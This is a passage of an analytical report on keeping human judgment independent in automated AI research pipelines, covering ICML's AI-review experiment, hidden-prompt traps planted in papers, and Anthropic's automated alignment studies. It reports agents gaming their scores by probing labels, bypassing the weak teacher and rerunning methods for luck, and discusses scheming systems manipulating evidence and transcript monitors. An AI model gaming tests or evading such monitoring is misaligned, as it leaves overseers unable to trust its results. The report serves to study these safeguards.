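Such judges can be separated from AI text at three levels. At the lowest, they judge papers without an AI system's help, which a team can arrange for an afternoon with printed papers and a room without computers. It is harder to find judges who have not read the pipeline's papers, because the team would have to control their reading for months, and colleagues could still pass on the pipeline's ideas. Judges who formed their standards before AI-written literature was common are the hardest to find, because no team can create more of them and most have kept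 reading the literature since then.

### A randomised ban on AI assistance

Only judging without assistance has had a large experimental test, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. In the main part of the conference, reviewers worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned large language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. In the examples it gave reviewers, ICML even ruled out asking a model for a summary.

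*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to the permissive policy and moved a random 10% of them to the conservative one. The table compares the moved papers with the rest.

| Outcome | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
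| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating of reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and rated quality were statistically significant. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated the reviews' quality. Adjusting for length halved the gap in ratings, so the chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

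The organisers also randomly assigned a policy to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either one. For 940 papers, Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper that these reviewers wrote under different policies. The average scores differed by only 0.002 points, and the quality ratings did not differ significantly. Reviews under the permissive policy were again slightly longer, with a difference of 5.5% to 7% across the two comparisons.

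### Little effect, or little compliance?

Limited assistance may make little difference to reviewers' verdicts, because those who used a model did so most often to polish their text or understand the paper.

Alternatively, weak compliance may have hidden an effect. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. All of them had accepted the ban in advance or said that either policy was fine. The true rate may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the organisers had already caught and overrepresented winners of the top reviewing award. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using a model, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy prohibited.

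Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a classifier of AI-generated text. Among the randomised reviewers, it labelled 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. They argue that the policy changed behaviour, so disobedience alone cannot explain the near-zero effects.

But a difference of 12.8 percentage points is small. The confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071 on a six-point scale. If the ban changed the behaviour of only 12.8% of reviewers, its effect on their scores could be eight times as large, about half a point in either direction, which could decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. If the survey is right and the ban changed the behaviour of 69%, the effect on their scores could be no more than about a tenth of a point.

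Neither measure of compliance is reliable. Pangram can misclassify polished human writing as AI text, and it misses reviewers who used a model only to understand the paper. The survey depends on reviewers admitting what they did, and its permissive group includes reviewers who had asked to use AI. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect of the policy, but not a sizeable effect of AI assistance on those who use it.

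The average might also stay the same if assistance raised scores for one school and lowered them for another, a change that would matter for lock-in. And the policies affected only how reviewers worked, not what they had read, so the experiment provides no evidence about judges who have avoided a pipeline's papers or who formed their standards before AI-written text became common.

### Hidden prompts and rejected papers

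According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers caught some of the people who broke the ban by hiding instructions in the PDF of every paper for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case.

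The organisers found 795 offending reviews by 506 reviewers and deleted them. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used a model in more than half of their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the conference's reviewer pool. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper on which an offending reviewer is an author, regardless of merit, so co-authors can have their papers rejected too.

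The flagged reviews made up about 1.5% of those written under the ban, far below the rates of AI use that the survey and Pangram suggest. Agarwal and colleagues say the method is easy to circumvent, particularly because it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It mainly catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the review.

The Transmitter (2026) reports objections to a similar scheme at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, said that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He had at first rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Some respondents to the ICML survey worried that unenforceable bans punish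 only honest reviewers.

A research pipeline could avoid most of this dispute by supervising its judges in person. A team could do this with a paid panel of 30, whereas a conference has thousands of unpaid reviewers working at home. The team would need to supervise its panel, because the threat of having papers rejected would not deter members who have none under review.

### Who will agree to work without AI?

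The ICML organisers surveyed past reviewers before settling on two policies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents said a ban on AI writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. A held-out panel could remove the need for writing help by asking people only to choose the better of two papers, but they would still have to understand the papers without AI help.

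Software developers have become reluctant to work without AI even when paid. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers by randomly banning it on some of their tasks. More developers than before declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was banned. METR concluded that the experiment could not reliably estimate the current speed-up. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the problem.

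Refusals can bias a held-out panel even if enough people accept. If those willing to work without AI were mostly sceptics of automated research, their disagreement with the pipeline might reflect how the team recruited them. At ICML, 16.2% of reviewers preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. Recruiting from that last group, for short and well-paid sessions, should reduce the bias.

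Judges who work without AI may also miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw the researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. The panel could record a verdict first, then read an AI system's list of possible mistakes and record a second verdict. This would give the team an unassisted judgment and keep the extra checking.

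### How much of the literature is AI-assisted?

Judges who work without AI may still have spent years reading papers that other people wrote with it. Researchers estimate how common such papers are by counting words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "underscore". Suppose a share p of papers would contain a given word if nobody used AI, and a share q actually do. The share of papers written with AI help is then at least

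(q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, 50% of abstracts in a large biomedical archive contained the word "these" in December 2025, compared with 33% expected from the earlier trend. If that trend would otherwise have continued, at least 25% of abstracts (0.17 / 0.67) must have had AI help.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied this method to almost 1.2 million papers, using hundreds of words. It estimates that 89% of papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by December 2025. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% for methods sections. Judges who read only methods and data would therefore see less AI-assisted prose, but still a lot.

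*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) puts the share at 54% for 2025. Different assumptions about how vocabulary would have changed without AI could raise this by up to 26 points, while the lowest estimate in the paper's checks was 36%. Only 0.81% of the year's papers disclosed any use. For computer science, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists an earlier estimate of up to 22% of preprints by September 2024. The studies used different methods, so the differences between their estimates don't measure growth alone.

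These percentages count papers with some AI-assisted text, not papers that an AI system wrote. Nearly all the astronomers who disclosed using a model said they used it for editing, and a corrected sentence need not express any view about which research is worthwhile. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that some of the excess may come from people who picked up the style by reading. Their figures would then be too high, but AI text would also have influenced people who were not using AI.

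Fabricated citations are also spread across many papers, so judges cannot avoid them by skipping a small set of bad ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched for citations of works that do not exist and projected 146,932 of them for 2025 across four collections of papers. Most were in papers that contained only a few and otherwise looked legitimate.

Judges cannot reliably screen out AI text. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tended to assume that the more readable text in a pair was the human one, but they found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. AI's telltale vocabulary is also fading. Saad and Ting found that its excess in astronomy papers fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026), a public pledge maintained by Hullman and Siddiq, calls for reviewers to decline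 papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated, but it describes such evidence as imperfect and not a long-term solution.

A pipeline team knows which papers its own agents wrote, so it could publish a list of them to help prospective judges avoid those papers. The list would not cover papers by other people who had adopted the pipeline's ideas.

Judges whose standards predate AI-written literature are already a minority in machine learning. Of the 1,414 people who answered the ICML survey's question about their PhD, 30.6% had received one in 2020 or earlier, and even they have presumably read many AI-assisted papers since. Ratings that experts recorded before 2023 come closer to this highest level of separation than any panel assembled today can, but they cover only old papers.

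### Does exposure change later judgment?

Keeping judges away from AI text is worthwhile only if the text changes how people judge work when they are no longer using AI. The biased writing assistant in the first section shifted its users' opinions. Two other experiments measured people's performance after an AI system was taken away, and their results conflict.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether information was true before, during and after talking to an AI system, in sessions over four weeks. They were more accurate with its help, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards fell steadily over the four weeks. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people used an AI assistant to diagnose a problem, then answered questions about it unaided. Having used the assistant did not detectably harm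 their performance, and less-educated participants did modestly better than those who had never had it. They answered the questions immediately after the task, so the experiment could not have detected a decline over weeks.

Neither experiment involved experts or research papers, and both gave people an assistant rather than AI-written text to read. The idea that reading a pipeline's papers changes an expert's standards is therefore still an assumption. To test it, a team could randomly assign researchers to read either the pipeline's papers or similar papers by people for six months, then ask both groups to choose between matched pairs of papers from rival schools. As in the comparison of old and new raters, about 93 independent choices per group would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as 70% against 50%.

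### How verdicts use up a held-out panel

Judges lose some of their separation from AI text each time they read a pipeline's papers. The renewal test described earlier needed about 170 comparisons for each school. If the team counted judges as exposed after ten comparisons each, a test covering two schools would use up 34 judges. They could then join the working raters, but a small field would soon run out of replacements.

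The team also learns from the panel's verdicts, even if it never trains on them. Suppose the panel has compared 100 pairs of papers, and the team checks 100 reward models against the panel's choices, seeing only each model's total score. All the models guess at random, so each matches about 50 choices, give or take a few. The team reverses the predictions of every model that scored below 50 and then takes a majority vote of all 100. This combined model would match about 79 of the panel's 100 choices, but on new pairs it would still be no better than chance.

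Real teams would rarely do this deliberately, but adjusting a reward model after each score and keeping the changes that raise the score has a similar effect. Test sets for measured results also become less reliable when teams reuse them this way.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed a way to slow this down, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A team works freely on training data but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm named Thresholdout. For each question, the algorithm compares the average result on the two sets. If the averages are close, it only confirms that they agree. If they differ, which suggests that the team has fitted quirks of its training data, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The noise stops the team from learning much about any particular held-out item.

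The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, n, as long as the number of times it catches overfitting grows no faster than n². But Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. Agents trained to find weaknesses in a reward model may behave more like that adversary than like an ordinary analyst. These results describe how the limits grow with n but don't give the limits for a few hundred comparisons, where the noise might be too large for the answers to be useful.

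A second result from the paper is easier to apply to a small panel. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, the team can have seen at most 2^k different histories, and the risk of a misleading result grows by at most that factor. Take a panel with 500 independent comparisons and a reward model chosen without any knowledge of them. By a standard bound, the chance that the model looks at least 10 percentage points better than it is can be no more than

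e^(−2 × 500 × 0.1²) = e^(−10)

or about 1 in 22,000. Each pass-or-fail verdict is one bit. After ten verdicts there are 1,024 possible histories, and the bound for the next model rises to 4.6%. After eleven it is 9.3%. A team willing to accept a 5% risk could therefore test an eleventh model, but would then have to replace the comparisons. If it had published scores to the nearest percentage point instead, two of them would already have raised the bound to 46%.

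The real risk would usually be lower than this worst-case limit, but the limit assumes that the comparisons are a random sample of the papers the reward model will judge. Agents change what they write as they train, so the panel needs to make fresh comparisons of current papers anyway. The team should announce only whether the reward model passed, and keep the panel's reasons private until those comparisons are retired. Otherwise, people could learn what the panel likes and adjust the agents to suit it.

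### Writing an answer before seeing the candidate's

Judges who have read the pipeline's papers may still be somewhat independent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them based on their own judgments of their answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had limited the models' reasoning to keep their accuracy low. Even when three judges from different model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

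Telling the judge to work out the answer again while checking did not help, and it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted only 1.2%. A judge that works this way approves a wrong answer only if it independently made the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems.

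Zhou tested LLM judges, mainly on mathematics, where it is clear whether two answers match. Expert raters could try something similar. They would read a paper's question and method, write down the result they expect and the evidence that would convince them, and only then read the findings. A rater of a sparse-circuit paper, for instance, might decide that the circuit should still explain the model's behaviour on a new kind of input, then notice that the paper never tests this.

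The protection would be weaker on such fuzzy questions. If raters' own answers are wrong 40% of the time, they could accept up to 40% of wrong conclusions under the same bound. They would come close to that limit if they had learned the same mistakes as the agents, so writing an answer first works best for raters who have also read different papers.

### What isolated experts miss

Isolated judges also miss real advances, because they avoid new papers. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which reviewers gave learning about new research as one of their main reasons for reviewing. If independent tests confirmed that sparse circuits had found a hidden fault, judges who had not heard about it would continue to underrate the method, and their disagreement with the pipeline would show only that they were out of date.

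An isolated frozen pool has the same weakness, which matters most when judges assess novelty or importance. To check whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, a team could recruit people from neighbouring fields, such as statisticians. It could also send isolated judges brief reports of replications and confirmed predictions, written by people outside the pipeline, so that the judges would learn what happened without reading the agents' explanation of why it mattered. The team would need to choose these results as carefully as it would compile the file of later results for a frozen pool.

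These measures cannot make an isolated panel as well informed as working researchers, so it should not have the final say on which approach is better. It is more suited to triggering a circuit breaker. If its choices differ from the reward model's by more than an agreed margin, training pauses and the judges receive the outside results. If they then change their minds, they had probably missed something and training can resume. If they don't, more opinions are unlikely to settle the disagreement, and training should wait for a test whose result does not depend on taste.

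## Testing results instead of rating them: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

If a test can show which research is better without relying on taste, a pipeline could reward test results and drop most of its raters. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried this in two 2026 studies of alignment research.

### Nine agents and one score

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to raise the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

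(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

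Their methods did not always work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, performance rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They tested one method with a simple way of scoring, so others might do better. (The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes one that had scored 0.78.)

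The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these shortcuts. Harder test problems did not expose the ones that relied on patterns in the data, because those problems had the same patterns. Agents can therefore exploit a measured outcome much as they exploit a reward model, and a good score on new problems doesn't rule out that they have done so.

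### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get a model to comply.

Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and the team's earlier results, wrote up a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated

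share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

and combined the shares using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

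The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The figure was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking, in which a model games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The agents had optimised these scores, so the results on other tests are more informative.

For each failure, the researchers held out a benchmark that measured the same behaviour in a different setting. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, the agents worked with text tasks, and the held-out benchmark tested models operating software tools. On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When agents optimised one benchmark instead of several, their gains did not generalise.

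The researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and it still helped. They also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation. The trained models behaved better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. Nobody had used Petri to choose these methods, so the audits are the study's cleanest test.

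These tests still depended on AI judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and scored the audits, LLM judges graded some of the benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 checked code written by other copies of the same model. An error that all these models tend to miss could go unnoticed at every stage.

The check for damage to other abilities was also weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it let through falls of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten, even though some runs started from the same model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

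In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is weaker evidence than the audits in the main study because it is a Petri score, which the agent was optimising.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written about at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented each idea and trained the model three times. The table compares the gap closed by the best of these ideas with the agents' results on the seven failures people worked on. Ideas that failed the check on other abilities count as zero.

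| Failure | Agents' best method (%) | Best human idea (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | 0 |
| Deception | 82 | 51 |
| Prompt injection | 79 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67 | 10 |
| Social bias | 60 | 0 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 26 | 12 |

The agents had a large advantage because they tried about 150 methods per failure and saw the score each time, whereas the researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it. For example, one researcher's idea closed 68% of the gap on deception but failed the check.

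Choosing the best of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were equally good and noise gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. That could explain part of the difference on sycophancy but not most of the other differences. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and treat the results as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

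### Did measured rewards keep ideas varied?

The agents mostly used familiar ideas even though they were rewarded for results. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used some form of training on preferences. The agents had all started from the same survey, so ideas that were already popular could dominate without any rater favouring them.

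However, on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to a different type of training once it scored better. Researchers in a locked-in field would have kept the old approach or avoided comparing it with alternatives.

For two failures, the researchers ran an extra agent that could use only methods an LLM judge considered novel enough. These methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The ordinary search may have missed a better way to reduce power seeking, although a single run is weak evidence.

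In the April study, agents that each began with a different research direction progressed faster and reached higher scores than agents without assigned directions, which soon concentrated on a few ideas. But in the August study, starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. The studies used different problems and models, and only the August agents began with a shared literature survey, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

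### Decisions that stayed with people

In the August study, people chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and the abilities that training must not damage. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. They also decided what counted as the same behaviour. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different problems, because a fix for one might not work for the other.

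People must also decide what the scores mean. Closing 82% of the gap on deception benchmarks does not mean a deployed model will deceive people 82% less often. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as proxies and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to optimise.

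The choice of benchmark can decide a scientific dispute before any experiment begins. If a pipeline rewarded only gains on these ten sets of benchmarks, the sparse-circuit paper would score zero, because explaining how a model works does not by itself make the model less deceptive. The ambitious school would disappear from the pipeline even if no rater marked it down. Researchers who learned from the remaining papers would then choose similar benchmarks, which would restore the feedback loop.

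The test proposed for the dissent review, in which researchers look for faults planted in 20 models, might be fairer. Both schools could take part, but someone would still have to judge whether success at finding planted faults predicts success at finding real ones. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

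### When the earlier judgment was wrong too

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people are unreliable at some of these decisions. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people get it right even if they can't state a rule. Deciding whether experiments show that a future AI system is safe is much harder to supervise.

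In their account, an automated alignment programme would have to estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Because the evidence would come from proxies, researchers would need to judge how informative each proxy is and then combine the results.

Combining the evidence can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, they turn even odds into odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that the results are either all right or all wrong, they count as only one paper and the odds are 2 to 1. Papers written by copies of one model and approved by the same reviewers could share many such assumptions without anyone noticing.

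Besides the errors that training for approval fails to remove, agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An alignment team might not get the chance to correct its mistake, because an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovered the error.

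This is a serious problem for any circuit breaker that relies on earlier human judgment. A panel of physicists whose views were fixed in 1880 would have kept approving papers about the aether, and an anchor set built from their ratings would have triggered an alarm when later judges rightly stopped approving them. Ratings of alignment papers from before 2023 may likewise contain mistakes that the whole field shared, and returning to those ratings would restore the mistakes.

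Bowkis and colleagues rely on the history of science and on examples of current models overselling or faking their work, many of which they say are still relatively easy to catch. They do not measure how often alignment experts misjudge research. Their case is strongest for questions that no experiment can settle in time, and weaker for the benchmark tasks in Anthropic's studies.

### Judging how the work was done

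One reply is that people can also judge research by how it was produced. The philosopher Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputation and how it was reviewed. Carlsmith argues that most real evaluation combines the two, and that evidence about the process matters more when the output is hard to judge.

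The August study used both. Agents had to write up each method before seeing its results, and a monitor compared the write-up with the code. Afterwards, another review searched the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, which the score alone might not have revealed. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Opus 4.8 carried out the review, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating as openly in their reasoning.

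Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating experimental science. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as arguments about overall safety strategy, where people can do little except think and debate. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in a specialised field out of an AI system's training data, then test whether non-specialists can reach those results with the system's help.

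They could also train a system on easy problems and check it on harder ones, to predict how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to check. This prediction could fail badly. Suppose one system has learned to give correct answers and another to give answers that satisfy the checker. Both get the same score on problems where the checker is always right. They differ only where the checker makes mistakes, which is where people most need the prediction. Bowkis and colleagues make the related point that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it.

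Researchers might be able to tell the two apart using records of a system's reasoning or studies of its internal workings, though Carlsmith cautions that a scheming system could manipulate some of this evidence. He also asks, "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?" Evidence about process can show that an agent carried out a sparse-circuit study honestly, but it can't show whether the ambitious school is right that such studies matter.

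### Keeping alternatives alive

A more modest defence of circuit breakers is that they only have to stop a pipeline from eliminating rival approaches before a decisive test. They can do this without identifying the truth. For example, a funder in 1880 could have supported experiments on the aether without knowing whether it existed.

Suppose the ambitious approach is better, but each yearly review has a 10% chance of wrongly ranking it below its rival. If a lower ranking ends an approach permanently, the ambitious one has only a 35% chance of surviving ten reviews (0.9¹⁰). If every approach is guaranteed a minimum share of the research, each wrong ranking deprives it of full support for only one year.

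The calculation assumes that each year's mistake is independent. If the reviewers share a mistaken standard, they could rank the better approach second every year unless a result from outside the loop changed their minds. A minimum share therefore protects well against random errors, but against the systematic errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, it only keeps the better approach going in case such a result arrives.

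Someone also has to choose which alternatives to protect. Bowkis and colleagues count this choice among the hard-to-supervise tasks because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. Reserving places for the ambitious and pragmatic schools would not help a third approach that nobody has proposed, or expose an assumption that both schools share. The novelty rule in the August study is one way to look beyond the known options, but it relied on an LLM judge to decide what was new.

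Preserving alternatives also does not settle whether a developer should release a system next month. If the two schools still disagree about the system's safety, the developer has a reason to be less confident and perhaps to wait. The breaker would affect that decision only if its rules let an unresolved disagreement delay the release, and the delay might have to last until someone devised a test that both schools accepted.

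## What each safeguard costs in research output: a worked pipeline

Raters don't judge new work during the hours they spend training, re-rating old papers or writing a dissent. Nobody seems to have measured this lost time in a working pipeline, so the example below uses assumed numbers, which we can partly check against evidence from peer review and software development.

### Forty raters and fifty papers a week

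Suppose 40 raters each work 5 hours a week, and every paper needs two ratings that take 2 hours each. The raters have 200 hours a week and each paper takes 4, so they can judge 50 papers a week.

The team then adds five safeguards. Five raters leave the pool to serve as held-out judges. The others serve 26-week terms, with 10 hours of training in each, and spend 10% of their rating time on anchor papers. One paper in five gets a 4-hour dissent review, which adds an average of 0.8 hours per paper. Judging also stops for a week of retraining after every 12 weeks of work.

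| Safeguard | What changes | Papers a week with this safeguard alone | Papers a week as safeguards accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 hours, 4 hours per paper | 50 | 50 |
| Held-out judges | 35 of 40 raters remain | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Training | 120 of 130 hours per term remain | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Anchor papers | 90% of rating time remains | 45.0 | 36.3 |
| Dissent reviews | 4.8 hours per paper | 41.7 | 30.3 |
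| Retraining pause | 12 of every 13 weeks remain | 46.2 | 28.0 |

The full calculation is

200 × (35/40) × (120/130) × 0.9 × (12/13) / 4.8 = 28.0

so output falls by 44%. The separate losses add up to 55%, but each safeguard takes its share of what the others have left. (If all the training fell in working weeks, the result would be 27.8.)

Scheduling the training during pauses would recover a little of the lost output, raising the total to 30.3 papers. Each term contains two pauses, in which every rater has 10 idle hours, exactly enough for the training. However, some raters would then get half their training in the middle of their term.

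The team could also expand from 40 raters to 68, which would let it judge 50 papers a week with all five safeguards. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the researchers in its August study, the extra 28 raters would cost $21,000 a week, or about $1.1 million a year.

### How long does a rating take?

Two hours per rating is probably too low. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 308 journal reviewers and found a median of 4 hours for a first review, worth about $179 of the reviewer's salary, and 2 hours for reviewing a revision. They recruited mostly through social media, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Austrian social scientists in *The political economy of academic publishing* reported an average of 7.35 hours.

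Hard results can take much longer to check. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) reports that 30 mathematicians met for two days to referee four AI systems' work on ten research problems, which is at least a day and a half of expert time per answer. After OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that checking them could take years (*AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*). The blogger thezvi wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had used an average of three hours of computing per solution.

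If a rating takes 4 hours, the pipeline judges 25 papers a week without the safeguards and 15 with them. If a rating takes 7.35 hours, those numbers fall to 14 and 9. The proportional losses are 39% and 36%, slightly below 44%, because the dissent review still takes 4 hours. If longer papers also needed longer dissent reviews, the loss would stay at 44%.

Rating time affects the result more than any other assumption except the size of the workforce. Doubling it cuts the final output from 28 papers to 15, whereas doubling any one safeguard cuts it only to between 24 and 26. A team should therefore time its raters before debating whether to spend 5% or 10% of their hours on anchors.

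The example also requires a lot of work from each rater. Five hours a week is enough for 130 ratings a year, while *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates that researchers in that field write 25 to 32 reviews a year. Raters would have to treat this as a paid part-time job, which may discourage the leading researchers whose judgment the team most wants.

### Do the safeguards get enough time?

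The calculation assumes that an anchor set already exists. If the team wanted 200 anchors, as in Yitao Li's experiments, two ratings of each would take 800 hours. That would occupy all 40 raters for four weeks and cost $120,000. Li's cost figures covered only the automated scoring.

Once the pipeline is running, setting aside 10% of rating time allows about eight re-ratings a week. If scores vary as much as they did at Duke, the team needs about 40 re-ratings to detect a general shift of one point, which takes five weeks. Detecting that one school has gained a point on another takes about 160 re-ratings, or 20 weeks. Both estimates treat repeated ratings by one person as independent, so the true times are probably longer.

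Five held-out judges are also too few for frequent tests. Testing a reward model before renewal took about 170 comparisons for each school, and each comparison means reading two papers. For two schools, the reading would take 1,360 hours, more than a year's work for the five judges. A team that renewed its reward model every six months would need about ten held-out judges, which would cut output to 24 papers a week.

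Training might also take more than 10 hours, since GAO put the extra cost of a first-year audit at 43% to 128%. But dissent reviews could take less time than the example assumes. If the team required them only for major decisions, as suggested earlier, and one paper in 20 involved such a decision, output would rise from 28 papers to 32.

### When AI produces work faster than people can review it

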